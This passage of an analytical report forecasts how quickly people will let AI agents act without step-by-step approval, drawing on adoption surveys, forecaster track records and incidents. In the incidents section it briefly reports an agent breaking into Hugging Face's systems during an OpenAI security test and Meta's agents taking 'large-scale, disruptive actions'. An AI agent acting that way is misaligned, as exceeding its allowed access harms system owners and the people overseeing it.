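| Large payments and trades | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |

People let agents act freely most often on reversible work, because at least one major agent already acts without step-by-step approval by default. Agents have less access to purchases because Amazon and some other shops block outside agents, and even less to large payments because some banks and brokers also block them.

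Reaching 1% for small purchases would take very fast growth, because it amounts to roughly 2.7 million people, more than five times a generous estimate of Muse's orders during the 2026 Black Friday sales. The figure is still far below the share of US adults, about a quarter, who say they would let AI make one kind of routine purchase without asking. If ChatGPT Wallet or a rival made a small spending allowance the default, free use could reach 80%, which would raise the figure to 3.2%.

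This method doesn't work for medical and legal decisions, because patients and clients mostly don't choose what the agent is allowed to do. If a hospital or regulator forbids an agent to prescribe drugs, it doesn't matter how many patients would let it. If the hospital later allows it, thousands of patients could be affected at once, including many who would have refused if asked. Willingness matters more for small legal tasks that people do themselves, such as disputing a parking fine.

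### Will institutions slow it down?

Forecasters disagree about how much institutions will hold AI back. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, they think adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

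Slides by Narayanan give two examples of slow adoption. Factories had to reorganise before they got much out of electricity, and self-driving cars took decades because they had to learn by driving and safety limited how fast they could do that. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it, which gives institutions many chances to control the outcome.

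The opposing view is that people will hand over control quickly because AI is improving fast, competitors are using it, and a few companies set the defaults. If models can already handle more freedom than users give them, as Anthropic argues, people could delegate more without any further technical progress.

The best-known evidence for this view is how fast generative AI has spread. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) have surveyed nationally representative samples of working-age Americans since 2024. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) report that 39.4% of respondents to the first survey used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. By comparison, only 20% of people had used the internet after two years, and only 20% had used personal computers after three. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a quarterly series, shows that use rose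 from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

An Edison Research poll suggests even faster growth, with the share of US adults using an AI chatbot every week rising from 52% in February 2026 to 65% in May (PPC Land, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the quarterly series, in which a smaller share of working-age adults used generative AI at all.

The comparison with computers favors AI, because a personal computer was a major purchase, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT at no charge. More importantly, these figures include people who use AI for anything, even asking for a recipe. They are strong evidence of how many people have tried AI, but almost no evidence about free use.

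Generative AI use at work is broad but far from universal. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but none exceeded 70%. Adoption was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. The researchers think responsibility and liability may partly explain the low rates, since some of this work involves care or safety. They didn't measure either factor, and current AI can't do much manual work.

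Their results on office work are better evidence that institutions matter. Clerical workers used AI less than expected given what it can do, and the researchers suggest that privacy rules, compliance rules and limited technical skills may be reasons. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy used it more than expected.

Companies also appear slower to adopt AI than their employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Part of this gap comes from counting a five-person firm the same as one with 50,000 staff. Still, many employees may be using AI before their employer has any policy on it.

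Bick and colleagues also have evidence that adoption could speed up. Workers who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others, and people whose workplaces encourage it are more likely to use it at home. Learning to use AI takes effort at first, but the skill carries over to other uses. If the same is true of agents, someone who lets one tidy their files might soon let it order groceries.

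Competition could add to the pressure to delegate. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of companies by AI use generate 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical ones, and that the gap is widening. Companies that have fallen behind may hurry to catch up, but most haven't kept pace so far, and AI output is a poor measure of how much freedom companies give their agents.

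Each side's best evidence concerns a different part of the forecast. Generative AI's rapid spread shows that many more people can get access to AI and try it within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about letting AI act freely where mistakes could do serious harm. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that reliability lags behind capability and that institutions slow adoption, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact.

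Adoption seems likely to be slow for medical decisions and large payments, where a bank, hospital or regulator can say no. The case for slow adoption is much weaker for reversible work on someone's own computer, where no institution needs to agree and one company can change the default for all its users. Adoption can also be slow at first and then fast, as it was with self-driving cars. They took decades to get onto the road, and then Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in less than two years.

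### What have forecasters predicted?

Few published forecasts are about delegation. The most careful ones come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly surveys a panel of specialists and people with a good forecasting record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median forecast among 339 experts was for AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the panel's figures for earlier years as 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027. "Assist" includes advice, so these figures are at best an upper limit on the hours people delegate.

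The Forecasting Research Institute's question about robotaxis comes closer to measuring delegation, because a passenger hands over the trip. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that robotaxis made up 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster on the panel, expected 2.2% that year and 17.3% in 2030, assuming that the share would double every year. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies deal with regulations city by city.

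The share would have to triple every year to reach 7.3%. Waymo's California rides grew by only 50% in the year to September 2026. Mayland's lower forecast therefore looks more likely, unless expansion into other states or Tesla's plans make up the difference.

The boldest forecast comes from the forecasting site Metaculus. In *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), only 20 forecasters estimated in late 2024 that 84% of US remote workers would delegate complex tasks of more than an hour to AI at least three times a week in 2030. Workers could do that and still review all of the AI's work before it had any effect, for example by having an agent draft a report.

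Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that, within a year, a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through agents and spending on advertising to agents would reach $5 billion. The 2026 edition graded this forecast a miss. Benaich's venture capital firm invests in AI companies, but the report publishes its mistakes. By its own count, 33 of its 69 graded forecasts were full hits.

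Estimates of AI's influence on shopping can make agents' sales look larger than they are. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* cites an estimate from the software company Salesforce that AI influenced about 20% of global online holiday spending in 2025. That includes shoppers who only took advice from a chatbot, and purchases an agent completed were a tiny fraction of the total.

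The payments consultancy Flagship Advisory Partners (2026) was more cautious. In January it called payment "the hard boundary to cross" and forecast that, in the near term, agents would mostly help people find products and fill baskets. Six months later, it found that the forecast had been right and was surprised to see no movement on agent payments among the top consumer brands.

Other commercial forecasts are less useful. The market research firm IDC (2025) predicted that 40% of job roles at the world's 2,000 largest companies would involve working with AI agents by 2026. That could include someone who reads an agent's summary once a week. Deloitte quotes estimates that the market for autonomous agents could reach $8.5 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2030, but spending doesn't show how much freedom buyers give the agents.

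### Should forecasters expect to be too cautious?

Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

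Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, although forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid change. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

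Capability forecasts were too low, but that alone is not a reason to raise delegation forecasts. A company can beat a benchmark as soon as it has one good enough model, while delegation requires millions of people to change their habits and often requires shops, banks or employers to agree. Better models will increase delegation only if people held back because earlier models weren't capable enough.

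Revenue is a poor guide to how many people delegate work to agents, because a few heavy users can account for much of it. Codex, for example, has few users, but they account for a large share of the AI output from OpenAI's products. Revenue could double if the same people gave their agents twice as much work.

Todd's own evidence suggests that forecasts of AI use were more accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so they underestimated it, but by much less than for FrontierMath. Most also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The one clear forecast about agents completing purchases was far too high. These forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but they give no reason to expect delegation to exceed forecasts as easily as benchmark scores have.

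### Do incidents reverse delegation?

People who see an algorithm make mistakes often reject it, as most did in the admissions experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. But the effect of hearing about someone else's bad experience seems to fade. Drivers' fear of self-driving cars rose after the fatal Uber crash in 2018, but by 2022 it had fallen below its earlier level.

An incident can end one company's business without stopping its industry. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024. Waymo kept growing, and its California rides reached a record soon after it paused freeway rides in 2026.

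AI agents have had incidents too. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of Benaich's report, describes an agent breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an internal OpenAI security test. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. Customers evidently didn't abandon AI, but revenue growth is weak evidence about delegation, because they could have spent more while giving agents less freedom.

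AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an August Ars Technica article about Meta's abandoned plan to replace many of its workers with agents, which had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". A month later, Meta launched its Muse agent to the public. Meta may have had several reasons for dropping the plan, but it didn't conclude that agents in general were too risky.

Even a one-year pause can greatly lower a forecast that assumes fast growth. Mayland's robotaxi forecast for 2030 assumes the share will double six times from its late-2024 level. If an accident led regulators to freeze the industry for a year, the share would double only five times, and the forecast would fall from 17.3% to about 8.6%.

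A change in defaults could also reverse delegation overnight. If a company responded to an incident by restoring manual approval, free use in the first example might drop from 80% back to 25%, and the overall share from 7.2% to 2.25%, even though many of those users would have been happy to continue. Adoption may therefore rise and fall rather than grow smoothly, and *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) argues that the way innovations spread through networks can itself produce booms and busts.

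After a serious incident, people and companies will most likely pull back from the product or type of action involved, while other kinds of delegation keep growing. None of these cases shows what would happen if agents emptied thousands of ordinary people's bank accounts in one week. That could set back agent payments for years, especially if the banks refused to cover the losses.

### Signs that would change the forecast

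Several figures would show whether delegation is moving faster or slower than these estimates. The thresholds below are judgements, and any company with the right logs could check the first three:

| What to measure | Part of the forecast | Delegation is likely to be faster if | Delegation is likely to be slower if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who go back to manual approval within three months of a new default | Free use | Under 10% do | Over 40% do |
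| Spending limits in ChatGPT Wallet, once users can approve purchases in advance | Free use | Most users set a limit and later raise it | Most still approve every order |
| First-time agent shoppers who use an agent again within three months | Retention | Over half do | Under a fifth do |
| Shops and banks that accept outside agents | Access | Amazon or a large bank lets them in | More follow Amazon in blocking them |
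| Who pays when an agent makes a mistake | Trial and free use | Card companies or the law guarantee refunds | Users must waive their right to complain |

The State of AI Report predicts that in 2027 a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents. Such a law would let agents handle more tasks without changing people's attitudes toward them. But cancelling a gym membership is much easier to hand over than control of a savings account.

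After a serious incident, the most useful figure would be the share of existing users who turned off autonomous operation and still had it off six months later. A survey taken the week after the incident would mostly measure how much the news alarmed people.
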